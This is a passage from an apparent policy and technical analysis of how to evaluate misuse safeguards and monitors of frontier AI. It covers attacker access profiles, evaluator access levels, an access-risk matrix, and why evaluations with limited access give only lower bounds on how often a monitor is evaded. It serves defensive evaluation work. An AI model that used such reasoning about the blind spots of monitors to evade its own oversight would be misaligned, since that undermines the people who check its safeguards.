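3. Collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red-teaming, existing datasets or automated attacks, and involve outside organisations in producing or checking it.
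4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can make old results obsolete.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim, and show the reasoning to relevant outsiders, with a public version if possible.

The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template that turns these recommendations into questions for developers to answer.

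Attacker access belongs in the first step, where the institute calls it valuable to name the threat actors and any assumptions but does not require an access profile. A developer could write only "malicious users". A more useful requirement would be that the safeguards must stop someone with 20 accounts and $5,000, who can see when the system blocks an answer but has no copy of the classifier. An evaluator could test that requirement, and a critic could argue that $5,000 is too low.

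The profile would also help with the third step, because the kinds of evidence correspond to different attackers. A test on an existing dataset represents people who don't react to the monitor, while a red team may see every verdict. If a monitor is reported to have passed both, readers need to know which result covers which attacker. The guidance also explicitly excludes measures against model theft. A developer would therefore have to look elsewhere for an estimate of how likely an attacker is to obtain the weights, even though that estimate determines which tests matter most.

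The law is less specific. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to address threats including poisoning and evasion "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider that phrase crucial because their respondents' systems differed so much in what outsiders could reach. The phrase also means that a provider must know what access attackers have before it can tell which measures the law requires. NIST's taxonomy names many kinds of access but doesn't require anyone to state how much of each an attacker has.

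### How much access evaluators get

Outside evaluators can't test a monitor against a well-informed attacker if the developer gives them only an ordinary account. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describe three levels of evaluator access to closed models:

- With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts, reads the outputs and receives basic documentation.
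- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of output tokens, and may allow fine-tuning.
- White-box access includes the weights, activations, gradients and training data, together with the developer's own evaluation results and design documents.

They argue that deeper access makes evaluations more accurate. A black-box evaluator can test only a limited number of inputs, and the choice of inputs reflects what the evaluator already expects to find. They also cite an argument that black-box tests can lead an evaluator to the wrong explanation for a model's behaviour.

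But access for evaluators creates risks of its own. Hurel and colleagues compiled an access–risk matrix from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, in a project that Google supported. It compares different types of access, from ordinary queries to the hardware that runs the model, with seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
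- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- stolen login credentials
- access that stays open after an evaluation ends

The report gives each combination a provisional severity rating and assigns countermeasures to the developer, the evaluator or both. These countermeasures give a developer an alternative to refusing access altogether. For example, an evaluator could inspect a classifier on the developer's machines for three weeks, after which access would end automatically. As the LLaMA leak shows, keeping the weights on those machines matters more than ending access, because closing outsiders' accounts does not remove copies they already have.

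The framework is less clear about access to the monitor. It lists input and output filters under black-box access, without distinguishing between an evaluator whose prompts pass through a filter and one who can read its scores or weights. Two evaluators could therefore both report black-box access but have different opportunities to find a monitor's weaknesses. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, whose levels Hurel and colleagues draw on, includes full access to the classifiers only at its highest level. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promises independent evaluators "sufficient access" without specifying how much that is.

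### Why less access can't produce an upper bound

Suppose that an evaluator sends 2,000 harmful requests through an ordinary account and gets past the monitor with 1% of them. The developer wants to know how often a criminal with a stolen copy of the monitor would succeed. Let m be the rate the evaluator measured, let S(evaluator) be the best rate that anyone could achieve with the evaluator's access, and let S(attacker) be the same for the criminal's access. If the criminal can do everything the evaluator can and more, then, leaving aside chance variation in the sample,

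m ≤ S(evaluator) ≤ S(attacker)

Both inequalities are lower bounds, so the test shows that the criminal could succeed at least 1% of the time but sets no upper limit. Even a perfect evaluator, who found the best possible attack through an ordinary account, would learn only S(evaluator), and the criminal's rate could still be higher.

Giving the evaluator the same copy of the monitor removes the second gap but not the first, because the evaluator may still miss the best attack. The measured rate is a reasonable estimate of the criminal's best rate only if the evaluator searches about as well as the criminal would, and the seven image-classifier defences show how badly a search with full access can fail. A guaranteed upper bound requires a proof. Without one, a developer can give evaluators more access than the expected attacker has, so that a mediocre search has a better chance of finding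 the attacks that a very good search would find with less access.

Evaluators also need this advantage because they have less time than attackers. Ten people working 40 hours a week for three weeks spend 1,200 hours on a monitor. If a service has 100 million users and one in 100,000 spends an hour a month trying to get past the monitor, those users spend 12,000 hours a year, and some of them will share what they find. Evaluators may make up some of that difference if they can see the monitor's score after every attempt, while customers see only whether the attempt was blocked.

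The RUSI matrix helps a developer decide what an evaluator's access might expose. The developer also has to compare the evaluator's access profile with the attacker's to decide whether the evaluation will be meaningful. If customers can make 10,000 attempts a month and the evaluator's contract allows 2,000, the developer needs to change the contract before the test begins.
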